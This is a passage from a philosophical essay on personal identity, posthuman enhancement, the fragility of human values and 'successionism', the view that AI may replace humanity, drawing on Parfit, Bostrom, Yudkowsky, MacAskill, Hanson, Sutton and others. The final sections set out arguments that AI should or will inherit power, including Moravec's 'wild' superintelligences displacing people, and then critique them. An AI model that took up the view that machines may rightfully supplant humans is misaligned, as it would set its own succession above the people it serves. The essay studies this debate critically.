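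The division case depends on this dispute. Someone who believes in souls can say that the man woke up as whichever of the two people got his soul, even if neither of them can tell which one did. The difference between the two would then matter a great deal to him. Parfit's conclusion is therefore only as secure as his case against the further fact. That case is good, but it rests on how implausible the alternative is and is not a proof.

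### Whether anyone would still have reason to care

Some critics think Parfit's view has a disastrous consequence. If no deep fact makes a future person me, they say, then I have no special reason to care what happens to him. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim. He replies that one can defend it but can also reasonably reject it, because Relation R may itself be a reason for concern. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, reports that Parfit still thinks it makes sense to want some future person to remember one's experiences and carry out one's plans. But this concern is weaker than the concern people usually feel for themselves, and it diminishes as the links to that person weaken.

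The critics need to explain why these links would be worthless on their own. People care specially about their children, and about colleagues who will carry on their work, without being identical with any of them. A later person who has my memories, loves the same people and intends to finish what I started is linked to me far more closely than my children or colleagues are. The critics have a stronger case about pain. I dread tomorrow's toothache because I expect to feel it, and it doesn't comfort me to learn that the person who feels it will share none of my plans. Parfit has to say either that the facts don't justify this much dread or that Relation R is enough to justify it. Neither he nor his critics have an argument that would persuade someone who starts from the opposing view.

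Parfit also thinks people would gain from giving up the belief in a special, all-or-nothing identity. In the 1971 paper he says this belief makes them more depressed by the thought of ageing and death. If he is right about identity, his death means only that no later experiences will be linked in certain ways to his present ones.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

On Parfit's view, a person considering becoming posthuman should ask how many of her memories, desires and intentions would carry over. Bostrom argues that enough could carry over for the change to be good for her. He claims that most people now alive could benefit from taking up some possible posthuman way of living. He leaves aside the cost, the risks and the effects on society.

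To support his view that some posthuman lives would be very good, Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. One day a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The tribe could reasonably suppose that so much land holds something valuable. Similarly, Bostrom says, the range of lives open to posthumans is so much larger than our own that it would be surprising if ours included all the best ones.

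Becoming posthuman through a longer healthy life seems to raise the fewest problems for identity. If a scientist were going to stop Bostrom's cells from ageing while he slept, Bostrom might fear that the treatment would go wrong and kill him, but he wouldn't fear ceasing to exist if it worked. The bioethicist Walter Glannon objects that nobody should want to live two hundred years or more, because the memories and intentions that make someone the same person over time couldn't span such a long life. Bostrom replies that he can easily imagine projects that would take centuries, that old people often remember early adulthood well, and that technology might improve memory.

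He is less certain about great increases in intelligence or emotional capacity. Bostrom thinks the case that a person would survive these is strongest if:

- the change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing any that she has;
- it happens gradually over a long period;
- she freely and competently chooses each step;
- her new capacities leave her able to exercise the old ones from time to time;
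- she keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
- she keeps many of her relationships and social ties;
- the change fits her life story and her conception of herself.

He thinks a change that failed some of these conditions could still preserve enough, and he doesn't think we should judge it by a stricter standard than we apply to migration, a new career or a religious conversion.

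Only some of these conditions bear on Relation R. Keeping one's memories and desires clearly does, but free choice doesn't if the relation can have any cause. Surgeons who forced an enhancement on a woman but left her memories and desires intact would preserve Relation R as well as surgeons she had asked for help. Bostrom includes choice and life story because he also wants the change to preserve what he calls narrative identity, which people who feel pressured to upgrade may care about a good deal.

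Bostrom's most general argument compares becoming posthuman with growing up. If our standard for identity is loose enough for a baby to survive becoming an adult, a human could survive becoming posthuman just as gradually. If the standard is so strict that the baby doesn't survive, losing identity in that sense is no misfortune, since nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to large changes as such. Like the toddler example against Williams, it is less persuasive for people with settled aims, which may be why he lists keeping basic desires among his conditions.

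### A dilemma for transhumanists

Weir aims his argument at transhumanists who hope to upload their minds to computers or replace their nervous systems with artificial parts. They say people should want this because it would let them escape death and live far better lives. This appeals to the ordinary strong concern for one's own future, which, if Parfit is right, makes sense only if identity is a further fact. But to show that the same person would survive the change, transhumanists usually say that a person survives if the right pattern of memories, values and dispositions does. That is a Reductionist theory, and Reductionism denies that identity is a further fact, so Weir concludes that the usual case for the change is incoherent.

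One reply is to keep the Reductionist theory and deny that it makes survival less valuable. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but has no interest in six-sided solids with square faces. When she learns that cubes are such solids, she should start to value the solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can sensibly stop valuing it. Which comparison is better depends on why people cared about survival in the first place. Many people who have never believed in souls still dread a visit to the dentist, which favours Sosa, though Parfit could reply that they too tend to assume their identity is all or nothing.

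The American philosopher David Lewis tried to make identity and Relation R coincide. He suggested that in a division two people were present all along, sharing a single life until the operation, and that both survive it. Parfit objected that Relation R can still hold without identity. If one of the two people dies soon after the division, someone psychologically continuous with him lives on, but he doesn't. As Weir notes, Lewis conceded that in such a case a person could reasonably want only that someone continuous with him survive, not that he himself survive.

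Transhumanists could instead accept that identity is a further fact and argue that it would survive the change. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a process that replaces 1 per cent of a brain at a time with silicon circuits that do the same work. He argues that a person would survive the first step, since otherwise the everyday death of brain cells might be killing us without our noticing, and that every later step is like the first. Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having a brain made wholly of Lego. Silicon circuits would do the brain's work and Lego wouldn't, but this difference answers Weir's objection only if preserving the brain's functions preserves identity, which is what Chalmers set out to show. If identity is a further fact, nobody knows how to check whether it has survived, and the cautious course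 is to change as little as possible.

Finally, transhumanists could stop promising personal survival and value Relation R for its own sake. Weir doubts that this would attract many people, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. Those who did value Relation R would have reason to choose enhancements that kept as many of its links as possible, and so to avoid the most radical enhancements.

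This is a serious problem for anyone who promises readers that they themselves will wake up in paradise, but it doesn't show that wanting to become posthuman is incoherent. If Reductionism is true, a night's sleep preserves nothing deeper than physical and psychological continuity either. By Parfit's standard, if an enhancement left a woman as closely linked to her later self as sleep does, she would have as much reason to look forward to the next day as she does on an ordinary night. She would have less reason to want a change that broke most of those links, even if it made her far more capable. The dilemma is also a weak objection to becoming a healthy posthuman who keeps her own brain and merely stops ageing, since she would still be the same person on nearly any theory of identity.

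## The view that humanity's survival is not enough without its values

Parfit thought that what matters in a person's survival is how much of her psychology carries over to some later person. People who hope that humanity will survive often think about the species in a similar way. They want later generations to still care about at least some of what people care about now, such as kindness, knowledge, music and freedom from pain. Some philosophers think humanity's survival would be worth very little if later generations cared about none of these.

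History suggests that survival doesn't guarantee good values. As the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in *Better Futures* (2025), most people since the beginning of farming have lived in societies that practised some mixture of slavery, the subjection of women and cruel punishment. These practices came from people's beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and often even the victims didn't see that they were wrong. Humanity survived throughout, and might have gone on living this way for as long as the planet lasted if those beliefs had never changed.

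### The loss of a single value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human "morals and metamorals". Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. He expects a future without this inheritance to be dull. He doesn't want the future to look like the present, though. If things go well, he expects a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he couldn't follow.

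To support this, he imagines minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part of it:

- A mind that never gets bored finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.
- Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
- A third cares about making real discoveries but not about experience. It fills the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible, since consciousness still partly confuses him.

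In each case, one missing value ruins nearly everything, even with all the others in place. He claims this of more than one human value, but not of every one. In a related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three whose loss would do the most harm, though he admits that making any such list is a fool's errand.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would see nothing wrong with endless repetition unless it already disliked repetition. He also does not think boredom is so useful that every successful mind would have it. A man who wants only good dinners has reason to try several restaurants when he moves to a new town, and then to eat at the best one every night. Yudkowsky thinks most minds built to maximise something would likewise explore for a while and then repeat the best thing they had found. He sees the human wish for novelty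 for its own sake as an accident of how we evolved.

He is right that intelligence doesn't supply values by itself, but his examples show only that a worthless future is possible. To show that one is likely, his argument requires a mind powerful enough to impose a single goal everywhere. A commenter in the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* objected that no agent could pursue one goal so relentlessly unless it gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over all the others. The examples also remove a value completely, whereas descendants who started with human values and changed them gradually might just have less taste for novelty, which needn't be a disaster. A monk who sings the same psalms every week for fifty years has less taste for novelty than most people, but few would call his life empty. The argument therefore applies better to a successor designed from scratch, including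 its goals, than to descendants whose values change gradually from ours.

Yudkowsky's view also raises the question of whose standard of worth he is using. Hanson, who defends descendants with changed values, asked him in the same discussion whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours. Yudkowsky replied that we judge the path evolution took by the values it gave us, so naturally it looks fortunate. That is consistent, but it means that the empty futures are empty by human standards. The mind that replays its best experience may be blissful for ever, and a hedonist would say that its life goes extremely well and that it is fortunate not to get bored.

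### Surviving and flourishing

The future could also fall far short of what was possible even if no one lost their values. In *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways to improve the future, increasing Surviving and increasing Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids extinction and any other catastrophe this century that would destroy nearly all the future's value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) multiply the two to estimate the future's expected value, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future.

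MacAskill illustrates this with a Surviving figure of 80 per cent and a Flourishing figure of 10 per cent, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. If people removed all risk of catastrophe and changed nothing else, the expected value would rise to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 2 percentage points. If they left the risk alone and made any future in which humanity survived as good as possible, it would rise to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

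He gives two further pairs of figures, and the arithmetic holds for these as well:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The ratio depends entirely on the starting figures, so someone who put both at 50 per cent would get 1. It also measures how much is at stake, not how much anyone could change. Nobody knows how to guarantee the best feasible future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against giving priority to flourishing is that people may not be able to do much to improve it.

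To explain why Flourishing would be as low as 10 per cent, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to live as they like, and at peace in a restored natural world. They argue that even this future might lose most of the value it could have had. Its inhabitants might own conscious digital beings and treat them as mere software, or might stay in one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with good lives. Theories of well-being that have the same implications for helping people today could also conflict about what future to build. A civilisation that could design its own members might fill the world with blissful beings who never learn or choose anything. This outcome would be extremely good on a hedonistic theory, but on an objective list theory it would waste almost all of the future's potential value.

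They explain that one flaw could greatly reduce a future's value because that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. In their simplest model, each factor takes a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is a half, but the expected product is only 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than 999 in 1,000 scores about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about 7 per cent as much, which is close to MacAskill's figure.

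The model shows how Flourishing could be low, but it is weak evidence that it is. The choice of five factors is arbitrary. The model also treats the factors as independent, but a society that works to protect freedom is probably more likely to work to reduce suffering, and such correlations would raise the expected product. If a future's value were the mean of its scores rather than their product, the average future would be at least half as valuable as the lucky one.

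Moorhouse and MacAskill define their scale by gambles, so giving a future a score of 0.1 means judging it no better than a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. They grant that this isn't intuitively obvious, and they stress that hoping for a gamble to happen is different from being right to take it. Anyone who finds the comparison absurd for a happy and free civilisation should put Flourishing much higher than they do. But MacAskill's main point doesn't depend on such low figures. If Surviving were 80 per cent and Flourishing 50 per cent, there would still be four times as much to gain from improving the future as from making survival more likely.

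### Why present people have a stake in later values

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar is concerned with what people would lose by becoming posthuman, even if the posthumans were perfectly content. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defends what he calls species-relativism, the claim that members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. For example, a father's pleasure in teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle depends on her finding it hard and his remembering how hard it was. A being that could master any skill in a second would not have this pleasure and might not miss it.

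Agar's claim doesn't imply that posthuman lives would be bad for those who lived them, since posthumans might value experiences that mean nothing to us. It gives human beings a reason not to become posthuman, much as Joe Bloggs has reason not to become Haydn. Bostrom's comparison with growing up suggests a reply, since most adults think growing up was worth losing some of the pleasures of childhood. Species also seems the wrong place to draw the line, since a person born deaf may get nothing from Haydn's quartets but is as human as Haydn was. The claim is more plausible if it is about differences between minds, but then it applies more to some radical enhancements than to others, and some enhancements would take away very little of what people now value.

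Scheffler gives people a reason to care about the values of those who will live after them. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's death. He asks readers to imagine learning that they will live out a normal life but that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so humanity gradually disappears without anyone dying early.

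Someone trying to cure cancer might well give up, because she needs later people to finish the work and benefit from it. Scheffler thinks the effect would go much further. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he expects people in this position to see less reason to continue their projects, care less about them and doubt whether they are worthwhile. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists activities he thinks might suffer, including political reform, having children, music, history, theoretical physics and possibly even the pleasures of food and sex. He takes the dismay as a sign that valuing something includes wanting it to last.

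Scheffler's scenarios remove later people, but much of the loss seems to depend on what those people would have cared about. If a historian learned that the world would be full of healthy people after her death, but that none of them would take any interest in the past, she would presumably feel much of the dismay she would feel if there were no later people. However, the argument only supports wanting our values to survive in a general form. A songwriter may be content if people still sing in five hundred years, even if they sing nothing he would recognise as a tune. Altshuler, in *The Significance of Future Generations*, even finds in Scheffler's argument a "blueprint for embracing a changing future".

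Scheffler relies on readers imagining their own reactions, so how far people would lose heart is uncertain. He also infers that people care more about future generations than about their own, since they regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe but not the fact that everyone now alive will die. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that the infertility case combines two losses, because the present generation dies and nobody replaces it, so our dismay doesn't show which loss we mind more. Hiller calls this an empirical question and urges philosophers to turn to social science.

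### What people say about extinction

Psychologists have some evidence on a closely related question, whether people find extinction uniquely bad. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would end humanity's future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his expectation with catastrophes that killed 80 per cent or 100 per cent of the population. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction uniquely bad if they saw a greater difference between 80 and 100 per cent than between no catastrophe and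 80 per cent.

Some participants read a different version. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it made people sterile. A third version added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it recovered but would have none if it went extinct. In the utopia version, humanity would survive or recover and go on for a very long time in a world better than today's in every way, with no wars, crime or depression. These are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad:

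| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American 855 and the student sample 196. The researchers recruited the last group, of only 71 people, through a newsletter and social media groups for people with such concerns. Among the American participants, results for the sterility version didn't differ significantly from those for the plain one.

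Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths, but that the quality of the future matters to them once they think about it. An earlier study of 183 Americans, reported in the same paper, is consistent with this. The better those participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (a correlation of 0.51). But besides describing a better future than the long-term reminder, the utopia version states that humanity will recover, not just that it could, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some of the rise from 50 to 77 per cent among the British participants may therefore come from greater certainty about recovery or from the mention of culture.

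The experiments also didn't test how people would judge a long future whose inhabitants had lost our values. The utopia version describes how well people live and hardly mentions what they care about. Half the British participants found extinction uniquely bad after a reminder that mentioned only a long future. They may have valued survival for its own sake, or they may have assumed that this future would be much like the present. In the study of 183 Americans, people on average expected it to be about as good as the present.

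The original researchers ran the American and student replications themselves. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports later surveys in which 66 to 70 per cent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, and 6 to 9 per cent thought it would be good. In the earlier American study, 78 per cent thought it would be bad. The later surveys broadly confirm that most people think extinction would be bad, but they didn't repeat the comparison with near-extinction, and one of the original researchers worked on them. When asked why extinction would be bad, participants most strongly endorsed reasons that included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Concern for progress fits the view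 that people want more from survival than just having descendants, though it doesn't show which values those descendants must keep.

### Preserving present errors

The main objection to the view is that preserving present values would also preserve the mistakes in them. If the rulers of ancient Rome had fixed their values for all later generations, we would still keep slaves. We have no good reason to think that ours is the first generation to get everything right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a range of moral outlooks and find that each condemns the world as it is. Opponents of abortion object to more than seventy million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans object that millions of children die from easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves emphasise farming, which they say gives tens of billions of animals lives of misery every year. Although these critics can't all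 be right, preserving present values would be safe only if nearly all of them were wrong.

This is a decisive objection to fixing today's opinions in place. Moorhouse and MacAskill count such lock-in among the ways to lose most of the future's value, because the first generation able to lock in its values might do so before thinking hard about them.

Defenders of the view usually reply that people should pass on their ability to reflect on their values and correct them. Yudkowsky says the future must also inherit metamorals, the higher standards people hold that lead them to give up old moral rules. The Quakers who protested against slavery in Germantown, Pennsylvania, in 1688 appealed to the golden rule, which slaveholders also professed. MacAskill proposes viatopia, a condition in which society can guide itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. He suggests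 that the risk of extinction would be very low, that many moral outlooks could flourish, and that people would make major decisions after careful reflection. He thinks committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake.

The reply answers the objection, but its defenders can no longer promise that the future will contain the things we love. If our descendants reflect well, they may decide that romantic love or the wish for novelty was a mistake, and we would have no grounds for complaint. This comes close to accepting the changed descendants whom Hanson defends, provided that they changed through reflection and not through drift or force.

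The reply also can't leave everything open, because reflection needs a standard. Yudkowsky's usual example of a worthless successor is an agent that wants only to make paperclips. It could reflect for a million years and only get better at making them. He argues in *Value is Fragile* that improving on human morals requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion exists only in human brains. Later generations would therefore have to inherit some concerns to start from, such as a concern for the truth and for other people's welfare. If they inherit very few, their reflection could lead them to almost any values, but inheriting many would also pass on more of our errors, and nobody has shown how to tell which concerns are worth keeping.

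Even people who begin with human values may reach different conclusions. One commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?* noted that people's morals vary a good deal, so a future that preserved some combination of them all might still horrify him. Reflection also takes time and resources. If Bostrom is right that selection could favour beings who devote no resources to anything that doesn't help them compete, those who stopped to examine their values might lose out to those who didn't, and the ability to reflect could disappear without anyone deciding to give it up.

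## The view that successors may hold values of their own

Some writers think that a future could be good even if its inhabitants shared few of our values, or at least that we would have no right to prevent it. They often compare our successors to children, who develop their own values and may surpass their parents. The comparison is most controversial when the successors are machines, because somebody would have to decide to build them.

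### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988), where he predicted a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and looked forward to it.

Moravec (1991) says in *The Universal Robot* that people have two kinds of heredity. DNA passes on biological traits, while example, language, books and lately machines pass on culture. Culture contains far more information than our genes and changes much faster, but so far it has needed human bodies and brains to carry it. A fully intelligent robot would let it continue without them. Moravec expects such robots to learn our skills, share our goals and be shaped by our values, so he calls them the children of our minds. Human beings could stay on earth in a kind of nature preserve, paid for by industry in space, while the machines spread through the rest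 of the universe.

On this account the successors start out with our values, so Moravec seems close to people who want those values to last. But in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he distinguishes "tame" superintelligences, which we could induce to look after us for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraint, and says that the future belongs to the wild ones. He accepts that robots could displace us from existence rather quickly, and thinks we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He also admits that we cannot adequately foresee what their world would be like.

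That admission weakens his claim that the machines would be "ourselves in more potent form". If nobody can tell what wild intelligences would care about, we can't know whether they would keep anything of ours. A human child has a body, needs and emotions much like her parents' before they teach her anything, whereas a robot would have only what its builders gave it. Parents also normally die of aging, not because their children displace them. The amount of information in culture doesn't support his claim either, since people don't value information by its quantity. Hardly anyone would care more about passing on a telephone directory than a lullaby, even though the directory contains more information.

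Moravec describes one way for people to join the machines. He imagines a patient whose mind a robot surgeon has moved into a computer. The patient can now think ten thousand times faster, but boredom keeps interrupting his long trains of thought, so he alters his mind to delay it. Yudkowsky counts boredom among the values whose loss would do the most harm, while Moravec treats it as an alarm that one can reset. The two could agree about a small adjustment, but they would disagree about who should judge when it had gone too far, because after enough adjustments the patient would be judging by the altered standard. Moravec is relaxed about this, and comments "That's life" when the patient's friends complain that he has become more like the machines.

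### Hanson's dream time

Moravec expects our successors to carry our culture forward, but Hanson (2009), in *This is the Dream Time*, argues that much of our present culture is a temporary oddity that they will probably not share. The title comes from the Aboriginal Australian idea of a dreamtime, whose events establish the values and laws that people live by. Hanson thinks our distant descendants will see our own period as a similar dreamtime, a brief, rich age when delusions shaped history.

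Hanson argues that average income has risen in recent centuries only because the economy has grown faster than the population. If income doubled just once every hundred years, in a million years it would double 10,000 times and grow by a factor of about 10^3000. That seems impossible in a galaxy with roughly 10^70 atoms, so growth must slow down a great deal. People in richer countries have had fewer children, but groups such as the Hutterites, a Christian communal sect, still have very large families. Unless a strong central authority prevents it, Hanson expects groups like these to outgrow the economy until most people live near subsistence, with little more than they need to stay alive and reproduce. He says they will still be "basically happy". He has since described such an economy for emulations in detail, though whether lives in it would be worth living is a separate question.

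The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that income can't keep growing at that rate. For poverty to return, people must also remain free to have as many children as they like, and enough of those children must want large families too. A commenter on the essay doubted that this freedom would last, since whoever was in charge would have reason to restrict it wherever it caused trouble.

Hanson calls behaviour adaptive if it tends to help a creature survive and leave descendants in the world it lives in. He thinks our hunting ancestors had many illusions that rarely did them much harm, and that ours do more damage because wealth protects us from the consequences, at least for a time. We also hear music and stories all day from specialists far more skilful than any our ancestors heard, and he thinks people in an artistic mood are easily deceived. He expects our descendants to shake their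 heads at how few children we had when we could afford so many, and at how much we spent on medicine that didn't make us healthier.

These examples mix false beliefs with values that don't maximise descendants. A man who pays for a useless treatment because he thinks it will cure him has made a mistake. A woman who has two children and plays the cello, when she could have raised seven, may not have made one, because she wants something other than as many descendants as possible. Hanson's forecast doesn't depend on calling her deluded, since selection would work against her values whether or not they were mistaken. But the forecast gives her no reason to think that her descendants' values will be better than hers.

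Hanson doesn't quite say that they will be, either. He allows that our strange beliefs might lead us to do "something quite wonderful, or quite horrible" that permanently changes what later people can do. He imagines our descendants writing tragedies about people who saw the long adaptive age coming, were horrified by it and failed to stop it.

### Cultural drift

In 2009 Hanson noticed that the world had fewer distinct cultures and that selection among them had weakened. By 2024 he thought he had missed the faster change in values within those cultures and had not considered how painful it might be to make behaviour adaptive again. He now calls the problem cultural drift. When many small, poor societies competed, a society that adopted ruinous customs tended to shrink or disappear, and others with better-adapted customs took its place. In a rich, peaceful and connected world, a ruinous custom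 can spread almost everywhere before anyone suffers the consequences.

In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson suggests that the drift is back toward the ways of hunting bands. These bands were fairly equal, settled problems by talking until they agreed, and kept a close watch on anyone who might become too powerful. Farming required more hierarchy and stricter obedience. As people grew rich enough to feel safe, he thinks, they returned to the older ways, which come more naturally to them.

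Hanson tested this by asking three large language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify each change. On average, 89 per cent of the changes they could classify from the last century were towards forager ways. The figures were 59 and 65 per cent for the two centuries before that, and 37 per cent for 1400 to 1726. This is weak evidence, because the models chose the changes as well as classifying them, and they learned from writers who often describe modern history as a move towards equality. Hanson doesn't report checking the results against historians' judgement. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that forager ways are maladaptive, which he has to argue separately.

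Hanson expects our civilisation to fall and be replaced by others, perhaps built by descendants of today's Amish and Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). He isn't pleased about this, and wants to save as much as he can of the world he has "known and loved", in which clever young people argue about big questions and then influence policy. He proposes using betting markets to forecast the effects of policies, so that people could at least agree on facts. He also suggests that large states commit themselves to a sacred goal they couldn't achieve if civilisation collapsed, or that smaller states aim directly at their own long-term survival.

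A person who thought the fittest culture was the best would have no reason to want any of this. Hanson treats adaptiveness as something values need to last, and he is willing to give up some of what he loves to keep the rest. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about what is worth preserving could accept that advice, and would mainly disagree with Hanson about how much we can keep.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

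People who defend changed descendants often move between three claims:

- Values normally change from one generation to the next.
- We have no right to bind our descendants to our values.
- Whatever outcompetes us is better than we are.

History shows that values normally change, but that doesn't make any particular change good. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the Nazis were human, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing power to them. Past changes also took place among people with much the same bodies and emotions, so we can infer little from them about how far values might move once people can redesign their own minds.

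The claim that we have no right to bind our descendants to our values is attractive partly because earlier generations made serious moral errors. Still, parents who have no right to choose their daughter's religion can teach her to be honest, and Patel thinks we might take a similar attitude to AI. The claim also applies to anyone who wants to replace humanity. A company that built machines that displaced us would settle the future for every later human who might have lived, which is a far more drastic imposition than passing on old-fashioned opinions.

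Even if values have changed in every generation and people have no right to bind their descendants, it doesn't follow that whatever outcompetes us is better. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives the example of a plague that kills all mammals. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Fitness is how well something survives and spreads in a certain environment, not whether anyone enjoys the result or is left to enjoy it.

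Few people would defend the claim explicitly. Bostrom suspects that it survives as a vague deference to the natural order, and it may also draw support from the history of life on earth. Evolution began with microbes and produced creatures that think, love and write music, so perhaps we should trust it to keep improving things. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view and gives two reasons to doubt it. First, suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life arises, it dies out before any creature can wonder about its origins. Every creature that did wonder would live on one of the other planets and look back on a long run of success. We would therefore see such a record whether success was likely or very rare. Second, even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, the conditions that favoured conscious, playful creatures might not last.

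Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, but he requires that our successors be conscious and have a welfare that matters. He regards a society without such beings as uninhabited, even if it is richer and cleverer than ours.

One could answer that the plague example is unfair because germs are stupid, and that only more intelligent successors would be better than us. This view is more reasonable, but its defenders have given up the claim that winning makes something better. They now need to explain why greater intelligence would justify replacing us.

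### The dispute over AI successors

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, begins *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) by reporting that the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Critics use the term "successionism" for the view that AI should, or at least may, replace humanity. Supporters of this view differ in what they require of a successor.

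Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (a method of training machines by reward), asks for relatively little. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by it:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that could control what happens.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
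3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but they are less certain than Sutton makes them sound. Governments have sometimes restricted a technology without agreeing about everything else. The most intelligent people don't usually hold the most power. And if the argument works, it shows only that succession will happen, and Sutton himself says the outcome could be good or bad.

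He has separate reasons for being cheerful about it. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. He also sees a great transition in the history of the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to beings that other minds have designed and understood. He thinks it is up to us whether to regard these beings as our offspring and be proud of them. In his view, we should not feel entitled to a good future just because we were here first, and should concentrate on our families and our own goals, which we can influence.

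Sutton's modesty about controlling the universe is appealing, but building a successor to humanity is hardly a modest, local project. His one substantial demand is that change should be voluntary. This would rule out much of what his argument predicts, because if succession is inevitable, people who don't want it will get it anyway. He could mean that each person should be free to live as before while power passes to successors, but people would then depend on those successors to leave them alone.

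Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI research firm Emerj, is more demanding. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports his idea of a "worthy successor", and his podcast, *The Trajectory*, is about how to define and create one. Above all, he requires a successor to be conscious and to keep developing new powers, a capacity he calls autopoiesis. A mindless machine that covered the galaxy in factories would not qualify, nor would a contented being that never changed.

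Requiring consciousness addresses Bostrom's worry about an uninhabited world. Continued growth is harder to defend as a requirement, unless growth is valuable for its own sake or reliably leads to something that is. A being could be conscious and keep growing, yet be cruel or miserable. Faggella has also written of an intelligence "above man as man is above rodents", which may be a discouraging comparison given how people treat rodents.

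Alexander, a critic, could accept some successors. He describes a good outcome in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humanity fondly, quarrel about politics and make art we couldn't understand. In a bad outcome, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He would want successors to be conscious, distinct individuals, and he hopes they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Any mind with a goal has some use for physics, but he thinks music may be an accident of the human brain that a ruthlessly optimised AI would lack.

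Alexander doubts that people could keep up with AI by merging with it, which makes Sutton's "augmented humans" less reassuring. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that any similar period for other kinds of thinking will end before merging is possible.

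Alexander's last requirement is that the successor not take over by force. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with their own hopes and dreams. He thinks even Page would want humanity to win if it could, and that this would be no more bigoted than Native Americans wanting English colonists not to wipe them out. This case is harder for successionists than the plague case, because the aliens have nearly everything one could want in a successor. It suggests that we can be entitled to resist the way a future comes about, even if that future contains admirable beings. It doesn't show that the aliens' civilisation would be worthless, or that we could object if humanity died out peacefully and left them the galaxy.

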